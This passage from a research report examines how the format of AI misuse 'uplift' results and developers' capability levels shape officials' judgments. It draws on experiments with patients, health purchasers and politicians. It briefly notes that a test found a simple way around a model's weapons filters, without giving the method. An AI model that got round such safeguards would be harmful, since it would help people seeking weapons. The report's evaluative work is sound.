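The "1 in X" format resembles a natural frequency, but the second number changes instead of the first, so readers must notice that 1 in 25 is smaller than 1 in 12. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, write that the format makes it hard to tell which of two probabilities is larger and that "1 in 100" seems more probable to readers than "1%".

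This inflation affected decisions about real money in experiments by Pighin (2023). The 1,039 participants each received a small sum, such as £1, and chose between losing part of it for certain and taking a gamble in which they might lose all of it. Fewer chose the gamble when the chance of losing was given as "1 in 20" than when it was given as "5 in 100", even in one study where the gamble was the better deal on average. The effect vanished when the gamble was better by a wider margin. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises an older review that came to the opposite conclusion, that small numbers such as "1 in 10" make an event seem less likely than the same ratio in larger numbers. Both findings are compatible with the advice to use one denominator throughout. The usual summary of the 1995 pill warning follows this advice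 by giving the risks as "1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000" rather than "1 in 7,000 and 1 in 3,500".

### The number needed to treat

For misuse, the equivalent of the number needed to treat would be the number of attempts with a model that produce one extra success. If the model raises the success rate from 4% to 8%, that number is 1 / 0.04 = 25. Decision makers might like it because it is a single whole number based on the absolute difference.

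The experiments give little support for using the number needed to treat. A larger number means a weaker drug, which is the reverse of what readers expect from a measure of effect. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence* describes a study in which 80% of participants accepted a medicine whatever the number was, and some of those who refused had misread it. Readers also can't tell the baseline from the number, since a rise from 4% to 8% and a rise from 50% to 54% both give 25.

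According to Benda and colleagues, there is strong evidence that the number needed to treat produces weaker responses than other formats, with six of seven findings supporting this. The statin trial only partly agrees, because responses to the number needed to treat were no weaker than responses to the other absolute formats. Sorensen and colleagues mention an earlier Danish study of similar design in which about 80% accepted a drug described by its number needed to treat, compared with about 60% in their own study. People who don't understand a number may ignore it and base their decision on something else, such as the disease or the price.

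### Pictures

An icon array is a grid of small figures, usually 100, with those affected in a different colour. If 8 in 100 people are affected, the array can show all 100 figures or only the 8 coloured ones. Seven findings indicate that people see a larger difference when the picture leaves out everyone who is unaffected. A bar chart whose axis stops just above the tallest bar, a common design in technical reports, has the same effect. If the axis ends at 10%, a chart of 4% and 8% shows one bar twice as high as the other and leaves out the 92% who failed.

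Full icon arrays come closest to a neutral addition to the numbers. They help people calculate differences, especially people who read graphs well, and mostly don't change how large the difference seems. But people who see a pair of them tend to say they are more willing to act than people who see only numbers. Bar charts don't have this effect, and seven of eight findings show some preference for them over icon arrays. Weak evidence suggests that icon arrays are better for identifying the most effective treatment.

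Adding a story about one patient who did well with a treatment also made people more likely to choose it. In another experiment, such stories made people less likely to choose the treatment with the best chance of success. The evidence is strong by the reviewers' standard, although it comes from only two studies. An uplift report that describes how one novice finished the procedure with a model's help could easily have a similar effect on policymakers, whatever the average results were.

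### Gain and loss wording

A treatment that lowers the chance of death from 10% to 5% also raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%. More people choose the treatment when they read about deaths than when they read about survival, and Benda and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong.

*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* found that the format had a large effect on general practitioners who were told to imagine that they were the patient. Of those asked whether they would take a drug that halved their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years, 90 of 132 (68%) said yes. When the same benefit was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 25 of 136 (18%) said yes. In a second example, with a patient at higher risk, the figures were 86% and 16%.

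These gaps are much wider than the one in the statin trial, probably because the researchers changed two things at once. The first question gave a relative figure about deaths, and the second gave absolute figures about survival. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, but real reports often combine them. A developer could accurately write that its model "doubled the success rate", or that the share of participants who failed fell "from 96% to 92%", which sounds like almost no change. The experiments covered choices about treatments, so it is uncertain how strongly the format affects judgments about an increase in harm.

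### Whether the more persuasive format is wrong

More people accept a drug after reading a relative figure, but Carling and colleagues argued that this alone doesn't make the figure better or worse at helping people decide by their own values. They made this argument in the pilot for their statin trial, *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects ...* (2008). Perhaps absolute figures mislead people into accepting too few treatments, because small percentages feel negligible even when the disease is serious.

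Relative figures also have advantages. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk Reduction in systematic reviews* notes that in medicine they are on average more consistent between groups of patients than absolute figures. A ratio measured in one group is therefore more likely to hold in another with a different baseline. No comparable evidence exists for uplift, but if the same were true there, the ratio would be the better figure for applying results from test volunteers to real attackers. Relative figures were also popular in the pilot, where 51% of the 770 participants preferred them to the other five formats.

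The usual reply is that people need the baseline to decide sensibly, and a ratio alone doesn't contain it. The Michigan and Danish experiments support this, since people made their own assumptions about the baseline or hardly responded to the size of the effect. In the statin trial, people with the same values made different choices depending on the format, so at least one group was not deciding by its values alone.

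Finding out which group went wrong is harder. The ratings can show that people who fear heart disease more accept statins more often, but they can't show how many people ought to accept. Economists would compare each choice with its expected utility, which multiplies how much each consequence matters by its probability, and the pilot study includes such a formula. With the average ratings from the main trial, a 2-percentage-point fall in the risk of heart disease is worth 0.02 × 80 = 1.6, while the cost and the daily pill, which are certain, count for 31 + 23 = 54. On this calculation, hardly anyone should take statins, and all six groups accepted them far too often. But people probably did not use the scales as the formula requires. Someone who rates heart disease at 80 and a daily pill at 23 is unlikely to mean that the disease is only three and a half times as bad.

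The evidence therefore doesn't establish that a relative figure is wrong whenever it persuades. Akl and colleagues were uncertain whether relative figures help people decide by their own values, and warned that they could lead to misinterpretation. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker reject the idea of a best format, because each one serves some purposes and hinders others. That is right as a summary of the experiments, but a report on misuse has a fairly definite purpose, which is to leave officials with a judgment they would keep after seeing the whole result. The two rates serve this purpose better than a ratio or a risk difference alone.

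Researchers could test directly for distortion by showing people one format, recording their decision, then showing them the full result and asking whether they wanted to change their minds. The statin trial came close, because participants saw all six descriptions side by side after deciding. But the researchers asked only which description they preferred, and the website did not let them change their decision.

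## Experiments on health purchasers, officials and politicians

Experiments on health authorities, civil servants and members of parliament suggest that the format of results affects them in much the same way as it affects everyone else. They might be expected to read results better than patients do, because many of them handle statistics at work and they decide for whole populations, where a risk difference translates directly into a number of cases or deaths. Officials also give surprisingly little weight to how reliable a study is. This is a particular problem for uplift results, because some of them come from very small groups.

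### English health authorities

In the mid-1990s, health authorities in England decided which services to buy for the people in their area. Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995), in *Evidence based purchasing*, sent a questionnaire to 182 members of 13 authorities in the Anglia and Oxford region. Members scored how willing they would be to fund two programmes, mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer) and rehabilitation for heart patients. The questionnaire gave the same results for each programme in four ways: the relative risk reduction, the risk difference, the proportion of patients who avoided the bad outcome, and the number needed to treat.

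Both programmes scored significantly higher when the results were presented as a relative risk reduction than in the other formats. Of the 140 members who replied, only three said they had realised that all four descriptions gave the same results.

The gap was wider for mammography, where the outcome is rarer. This is to be expected, because the same relative change looks less impressive in absolute terms when the outcome is rarer. Successful misuse of an AI model is presumably very rare too, so the choice of format could matter even more when reporting it.

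In most of the experiments on patients, each person saw one format, so the researchers could only compare groups. In this study the same members scored all four formats, and many of them must have given different scores to identical evidence, which a difference in values between groups can't explain. However, listing four results and asking for a score for each implies that the results differ, and this may have encouraged members to look for a best one.

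### Percentage changes and percentage points

Thirty years later, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, found a similar effect among local officials in the United States. In November 2025, 1,713 city and county employees each looked at four tables, each comparing two invented programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. For each table, they chose which programme, if either, they would recommend. The researchers randomly varied 15 details of each programme, including its effect, its cost and how it had been evaluated. This design, called a conjoint experiment, let them estimate how much each detail contributed to the choice.

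The size of the effect mattered most. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they read the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations.

In the housing version, all participants learned at the start that the city's eviction rate was 6%. A large effect was half a standard deviation, or 1.5 percentage points, which is a 25% fall. Officials who read about percentage points could therefore work out the percentage change, and those who read the percentage change could work out the percentage points. The wording still affected their recommendations, so, as in the experiments on patients, giving people the baseline did not cancel the effect of a relative figure.

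Only 0.7% of the officials the researchers emailed took part, and most were staff or lower-level managers (2.5% held elected office). Because the formats were varied at random, the comparison between them is still sound for those who answered. It is less certain that the gap would be the same size among senior officials.

### Uncertainty and the quality of a study

Reviews of the research on patients found no experiments on how stating uncertainty changes people's judgment of a difference. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this on 400 people working on aid to poorer countries. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies. The rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations, mainly the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

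Participants first estimated how much an invented programme, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrolment from 90%. They did this by spreading probabilities over a range of possible effects, which showed how sure they were as well as what they expected. They then saw two study results, with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none, and gave a new estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the new evidence:

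new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

If k is 0, the person ignores the study, and if k is 1, the person adopts its result. The ideal value comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

k = variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

Suppose someone expects a gain of 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and then reads about a study that found a gain of 4. If the study's 95% confidence interval extends 2 points either side of its result, their estimate should move about half of the way to that result (k ≈ 0.5), to about 3. If the interval extends 5 points either side, the estimate should move only about 13% of the way (k ≈ 0.13), to about 2.3.

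Participants adjusted too little for this distinction. Among answers with k between 0 and 1, people gave imprecise results about 0.12 more weight, relative to precise ones, than they should have under Bayes' rule. This estimate is shaky because only 55% of all answers fell in that range, and when Vivalt and Coville included somewhat more extreme answers, it dropped to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. They found firmer evidence that people changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. Neither tendency differed significantly between policymakers and researchers, so research training did not obviously protect people from either.

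Participants did take some account of the intervals. In another part of the study, 308 of them divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would actually carry out one person's choice. People who saw wide intervals for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers, and 5.7 points more to research, than people who saw narrow ones. A confidence interval can therefore make decision makers more cautious, though probably not cautious enough.

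Vivalt and Coville also looked for a better way to convey precision, this time with online workers instead of policymakers. The workers received 100 tokens and said how many they would pay to see studies of varying precision. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would have paid about 40 for the most precise study and 5 for the least precise. Workers offered 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw sample sizes for the same studies, which is slightly closer to the ideal but still far from it. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for the 95% interval from identical data, apparently because 99% sounded more reliable, although the 99% interval has to be wider and adds no information.

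Sample sizes probably wouldn't help officials much. When Spohn and colleagues raised a study's sample from 20 people to 5,000, officials became only 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend the programme. A statistically significant result added 4.2 points compared with a non-significant one. A randomized experiment added 2.2 points compared with a focus group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These details might have counted for more in a shorter table, although the researchers' pilot studies found no consistent difference between tables with fewer than 10 details and those with more than 20.

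The officials also rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated and more likely to work elsewhere, although the researchers had assigned the effects at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. It is a serious problem for readers of uplift studies, because small studies produce extreme ratios by chance. A reader prone to it would take the threefold ratio from the first attempt in the Los Alamos pilot as a sign of a good study, when the ratio is partly a result of the pilot having only ten participants.

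### Differences of scale

Officials notice when one effect is larger than another, but they respond weakly to how much larger it is. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, recruited 191 US federal officials from 22 agencies whose jobs involved evidence about programmes. Each official read about six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, from under $1,000 to $1 billion. Toma and Bell varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it. They used these to calculate the programme's total impact in person-years, which could differ by a factor of up to 1,000 between versions of the same programme.

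They summarised the answers as an *elasticity*, roughly the percentage by which an official's valuation rises when the impact rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 means a programme with ten times the impact is valued ten times as highly. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued ten times the impact only about twice as highly. Among 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21.

An official may have good reasons for an elasticity below 1. A department with a fixed budget can't pay a thousand times as much for a programme, however effective it is. But two simple aids changed the answers without changing anything about the programmes, which suggests that part of the problem was the difficulty of the calculation:

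| What officials saw | Elasticity | Rise in valuation for ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | About 2.1 times |
| The same, with the yearly cost per person helped already worked out | 0.53 | About 3.4 times |
| Two versions of a programme side by side | 0.59 | About 3.9 times |

The cost per person is the more convincing aid, because officials could have calculated it themselves. The side-by-side display showed two versions of one programme that differed only in their impact, so some officials may have guessed what the researchers were testing. The improvement roughly doubled when members of the public received both aids together.

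The low elasticity is compatible with the finding that effect size influenced local officials more than anything else. The experiment on local officials mostly compared a large effect with none, whereas Toma and Bell compared effects that differed by factors of 10 to 1,000. An official can care a great deal about whether a programme works and still have little sense of the difference between helping 1,000 people and helping 100,000. Officials could be similarly insensitive to the number of extra attacks that a model might make possible.

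### Gains and losses

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised the best-known framing experiment in 1981, and researchers have since repeated it with officials and politicians. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) used it in a survey of 2,878 staff at the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then Britain's foreign aid ministry. Participants imagined a disease that would infect 12,000 people. Half read that one treatment would save 4,000 of them for certain, while another had a one-third chance of saving all 12,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other half read the same options, described as deaths. With the first treatment, 8,000 people would die for certain, and with the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that everyone would.

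In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave a version of the problem to serving members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The article's supporting materials give the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens.

| Participants | Chose the gamble when they read about lives saved | Chose the gamble when they read about deaths |
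|---|---|---|
| World Bank and DfID staff | 22% | 65% |
| Members of parliament | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens of the same countries | 36% | 71% |

The wording shifted the politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and the citizens' by 35, so the politicians were no less susceptible to it. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) also found an effect of gain and loss wording among 440 local politicians in the United States. In the version for World Bank and DfID staff, the text about lives saved did not say that the other 8,000 people would die, so the two descriptions were not perfectly equivalent. The gap between responses to them was still similar to the one in the 1981 experiment.

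Banuri and colleagues repeated the test with 81 DfID economists at a staff retreat, who answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. The gap between answers to the two wordings was no smaller when the economists discussed the question in pairs. The researchers suggest that this is because each pair saw only one wording, and neither answer to it is wrong. Colleagues who have all read the same one-sided summary can likewise discuss it without discovering that another description would have led them to a different conclusion.

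Participants who read about deaths were more willing to gamble, apparently because they found a certain loss hard to accept, so these results do not mean that alarming language makes officials cautious. In a decision about an AI model, officials may see the certain loss as the attacks that a release makes possible or as the benefits that a ban takes away. Whether alarming language made them more or less cautious would depend on which loss they had in mind.

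### Political beliefs

Officials can also misread a result because of its subject. In the same survey, Banuri and colleagues showed participants a table of numbers and asked which of two conclusions it supported. For some participants, the table described whether a skin cream healed rashes, and for others the same numbers described whether a higher minimum wage had raised the incomes of the poorest 40%. The researchers chose the numbers so that looking at only one row or column gave the wrong answer, and participants had to compare proportions to get the right one.

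With the skin cream labels, 65% answered correctly, but with the minimum wage labels only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. People were more often right when the correct answer suited their views on inequality. This explains only part of the gap, since those with the most extreme views were just 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate than neutral colleagues when the data contradicted their views. The minimum wage text was also more complicated, which may have lowered accuracy for everyone.

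Discussion did seem to help with this task. Accuracy rose by 12% when the DfID economists worked in pairs, although some of the improvement may have come from practice, since they were answering the same question for the second time. A table has a correct reading that one colleague can point out to another. Officials who already hold strong views about regulating AI may need a colleague to check their reading even when a report gives them both success rates.

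### Applying the findings to AI misuse

None of these experiments asked participants to judge a result about an AI model, so any lessons for uplift studies have to be inferred from other subjects. The inference is strongest for relative figures. English health authorities and American local officials both responded more favourably to relative figures, three decades apart and on unrelated topics, and the experiments on patients point the same way. Officials reading about AI would probably do the same. The finding that officials overlook sample size and study design rests mainly on one survey with a very low response rate, but nothing about it seems specific to housing or crime.

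The size of the effect is much less certain. Nearly all these officials were considering programmes meant to do good, whereas an uplift result describes an added danger. The stronger response to good news suggests that people who want a programme to succeed may welcome a large effect and examine it less critically. It is unclear which result counts as good news when the subject is a dangerous capability. An official who hopes to approve a release might readily believe a small effect, and one who already favours restrictions a large one.

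The experiments also differed from real decisions. Most participants answered alone, within minutes and with nothing at stake, while a minister deciding about an AI model would have advisers, some with access to secret intelligence about who might attempt an attack. Advisers could catch a misleading ratio before it reached the minister, but they could also introduce one in their summary, which may be all the minister reads. Nothing in the experiments suggests that advisers are much less susceptible to format.

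## Probability words and capability levels

Policymakers often receive a word such as "unlikely", or a level such as "High", instead of a ratio or a success rate. This spares them the arithmetic, but readers disagree widely about what the words mean. Readers can also mistake a level for a measure of how large a risk is, when it may only indicate how strong the evidence is or which precautions a company has taken.

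### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives probability words fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, "likely" meant a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood these meanings. They recruited 223 people around the University of Illinois, showed them 13 sentences adapted from the report, and asked what probability its authors had in mind. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

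| Term | The panel's definition | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without ranges in the sentences, people's estimates were too close to 50%, and a quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. Even with ranges in the sentences, 41% of estimates contradicted the panel's definitions, down from 53%. The figures for the two negative terms may overstate the problem, because three of the six sentences contained a second negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

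A later study of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries had similar results. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants read "very likely" as about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print a range with each term and to let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example to "likely (65%–75%)".

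If a developer says a model is "very unlikely" to help a novice make a weapon, some readers may therefore think the chance is one in three. Even a reader who knows the panel's scale would learn little about a catastrophic risk, because the scale's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", means anything under 1%, which includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a million.

### Sherman Kent and the intelligence agencies

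A probability phrase can mean different odds even to the people who agreed to use it. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Kent, who had helped write the warning, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

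Kent and a colleague drew up a scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing the scale in every report. A CIA survey suggested that such a scale was needed. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

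US intelligence agencies now have an official scale, but it doesn't match the climate panel's. "Very unlikely" means 5 to 20% in an intelligence report and under 10% in a climate report. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) points out that readers often ignore such guidelines, so they may not notice the difference.

Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to modify it with a word like "serious". Ordinary readers don't know this rule. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people disagree more about "possible" than about any other common probability term, with some putting it near zero and others near 50%. AI developers often write that they "could not rule out" a risk, which is equivalent to calling it possible and leaves readers to supply their own odds.

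### Words and numbers in risky decisions

Probability words may affect decisions even when readers translate them into the right numbers. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 people in Britain a series of lottery tickets that paid either £2 or nothing. For each ticket, 51 participants read the chance of winning as a percentage and 149 read one of the climate panel's phrases. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell. A ticket with a 75% chance is worth £1.50 on average. People who saw the percentage asked for £1.54, and people who read "likely" asked for £1.40. When the researchers compared only people who took "likely" to mean about 75% with similar people who had seen the number, a gap of about 23p remained.

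Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a tendency to avoid gambles with unknown odds. Someone who guesses that "likely" means 75% can't be sure that the guess is right. If this explanation is correct, a glossary would not fully solve the problem. But the group that saw percentages was small, and the difference between £1.54 and £1.40 could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The researchers also found no significant difference for "unlikely" or "exceptionally unlikely", the terms a report on misuse would most likely need.

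People generally prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them as words. Research cited by Bodenberger and Thommes suggests one reason is that vague words protect a forecaster's credibility when the forecast turns out to be wrong. A company whose model might later contribute to an attack has the same incentive to be vague. There are also honest reasons to use words. The climate panel chose them partly because its experts disagreed and some probabilities were hard to measure. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns that numbers can suggest more precision than the evidence justifies and that less numerate people may misread them. Giving a range avoids the false precision but probably doesn't help less numerate readers.

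An official who asks an AI model to summarise a report lets the model choose the words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to pick one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same data again, but stronger phrases did not reliably go with higher numbers, especially when describing certainty.

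### Whether a range costs trust

Officials and companies may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment). Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

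| What participants read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, while the caveat reduced both. Perhaps readers of the caveat imagined an error much larger than the 5% or so that the range allowed. Over the first four experiments combined, a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

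One of the other experiments used a range nearly as wide as those in many uplift studies. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Showing both ends of the range did not significantly reduce their trust in the number, but writing the same range as "±99,000" did. In a similar experiment on migration, neither version reduced trust. An uplift report should therefore probably print both ends. However, the interval in a small uplift study often includes zero, which none of these ranges did, and readers may react differently to a result that could mean no effect.

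Fear of losing trust is therefore a poor reason to omit a range. But readers may not grasp how much uncertainty a range expresses. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people did not rate the number as significantly more or less uncertain. In an earlier experiment, aid officials also distinguished too little between precise and imprecise studies.

### Processed meat in group 1

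On 26 October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, placed processed meat in group 1, "carcinogenic to humans". The same group includes tobacco, asbestos and diesel fumes (NDTV, 2015), so many people understandably concluded that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

An IARC group reflects how sure scientists are that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. Smoking and processed meat are both in group 1 because the evidence for both is strong. Smokers are at least 15 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, while IARC (2015) gave an 18% increase in the risk of bowel cancer for every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily (a risk ratio of 1.18). Red meat went into group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", because the evidence from studies of people was limited.

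The press release did not include a baseline rate. About 6 in 100 people in Britain get bowel cancer at some point in their lives, and an 18% increase would raise this to about 7 in 100. Cancer Research UK (2024) describes a newer study of half a million British adults, in which people who ate about 79 grams of red and processed meat a day had a 32% higher risk than those who ate less than 11 grams. Over almost seven years, 45 in 10,000 of the people who ate little meat developed bowel cancer, so a 32% increase means about 14 extra cases per 10,000. That looks far smaller than the lifetime increase of 1 in 100, mainly because it covers only seven years, so an absolute figure needs a time period as well as a baseline.

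IARC said in its press release that the risk to an individual "remains small", and in a video (IARC, 2015) it compared that risk to the risk of lung cancer from passive smoking. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues nevertheless attribute the widespread alarm largely to the agency's failure to distinguish clearly between whether meat can cause cancer and how often it does.

Sales figures suggest that the public reaction was real but moderate. Bacon sales at large British supermarkets were 17% lower in the week of the announcement than a year before, according to Food and Drink Technology's *Processed meat cancer scare sees sales drop* (2015). Sales had already fallen by 6.5% over the previous 12 weeks, so the announcement probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the drop. The Grocer (2015) put the lost sales of bacon and sausages at £3 million in two weeks. FoodNavigator's *WHO report hits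 already-falling bacon and sausage sales* (2015) reported that bacon sales were still 15.2% down on the year before in the third week.

These shoppers may have understood the risk. IARC said its findings supported existing advice to eat less meat, and someone might reasonably give up bacon to avoid an extra 1-in-100 chance of cancer. The sales figures can't show how many people would have done the same after reading the absolute risk.

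### What developers' levels assert

AI developers use levels to decide which safeguards a model needs. The labels look alike but describe different things:

| Label | What it describes | What it means for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" | A capability | The model could give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons |
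| Anthropic's "ASL-3" | A set of safeguards | Anthropic has added filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection against theft of the model |
| Anthropic's "CB-1" | A capability threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic's "CB-2" | A capability threshold | The model could significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert support, to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes |

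None of these labels gives the probability of an attack, or even the success rate in a test. OpenAI's scale has a level above "High", called "Critical".

A developer may apply a level without having found the capability it describes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards after tests that included trials of bioweapons planning. It wrote that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

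A confidence interval shows that a model exceeds a threshold only if the whole interval lies above it, and rules this out only if the whole interval lies below it. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards when a model more than triples the success rate. In the invented study with 100 people in each group, where 4% succeeded without the model and 8% with it, the interval for the ratio ran from 0.6 to 6.4. The company could neither show that the model exceeds the threshold nor rule it out, so a cautious policy would require the safeguards. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 1.4 to 2.9, and the company could rule it out. The smaller study would therefore lead to a higher capability level, even though the model is equally capable in both cases.

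IARC's group 1 requires strong evidence that a danger exists, while a precautionary level requires only that the evidence of safety is too weak. Reading "ASL-3" as a finding that the model helps terrorists is therefore a bigger mistake than reading group 1 as a description of the size of a risk. Even specialists can blur the distinction. Adam Gleave, who leads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wrote after the release that Anthropic thought the model "could provide significant uplift to terrorists". This is accurate if "could" means "might, for all we know", but many readers would take it to mean that the model is able to do so. An official may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a precautionary level as a formality when the data are compatible with a large effect.

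The experiments on verbal scales tested probability words, not labels like these, so they don't show how often officials make either mistake.

### The case for and against levels

The main advantage of a level is that it ties a result to an action. An official who reads that a model doubled the success rate still has to decide whether that is a lot. With levels, the company makes that judgment before seeing the result, when it has less reason to explain away an inconvenient number. A level also lets a company act before the evidence is conclusive, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Companies can raise the level quickly and lower it if later tests are reassuring.

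Reporting a capability level also avoids disclosing dangerous details. An attacker might learn from a full account of an uplift trial which steps defeat most novices and which of those steps a model makes easier. That risk is a good reason to withhold the task and the participants' answers, but a weaker reason to withhold the two success rates, from which an attacker could learn very little.

The main disadvantage of a capability level is that it doesn't show how far a model is from the threshold or how sure the developer is. A model just above the threshold gets the same level as one far above it, and once all of a company's leading models have the same level, it no longer helps to compare them. The definitions also depend on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", and readers may disagree about what these mean as much as they do about "likely".

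The meaning of a level can also change while its name stays the same. Nine days before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it relaxed the standard by dropping the requirement to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft by employees with access to systems that process them. Anthropic called the change minor, but an official who had read the earlier version would not have known about it from the label. The label also does not show how well the safeguards work. FAR.AI found a simple way around the model's filters in a six-hour test.

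Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These usually end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", so the decision maker doesn't know how certain the claim is. They examined a small part of one such argument, in which seven components all had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They doubt that developers could often justify such high figures, which suggests that there is usually considerable doubt behind a confident yes or no.

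Developers could keep the advantages of levels and avoid much of the confusion by printing the numbers beside the word, as Budescu recommended for the climate panel. Next to "ASL-3" or "High", an official would need the success rates with and without the model, the uncertainty interval, and a plain statement of whether the tests found the capability or only failed to rule it out.

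## Two trials reported as finding no significant uplift

Two of the best-known uplift studies reported no statistically significant difference between people with an AI model and a control group, although in both studies the people with a model did better on most of the tasks. Officials can easily take "no statistically significant difference" to mean that a model is safe.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

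OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher in the other group. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

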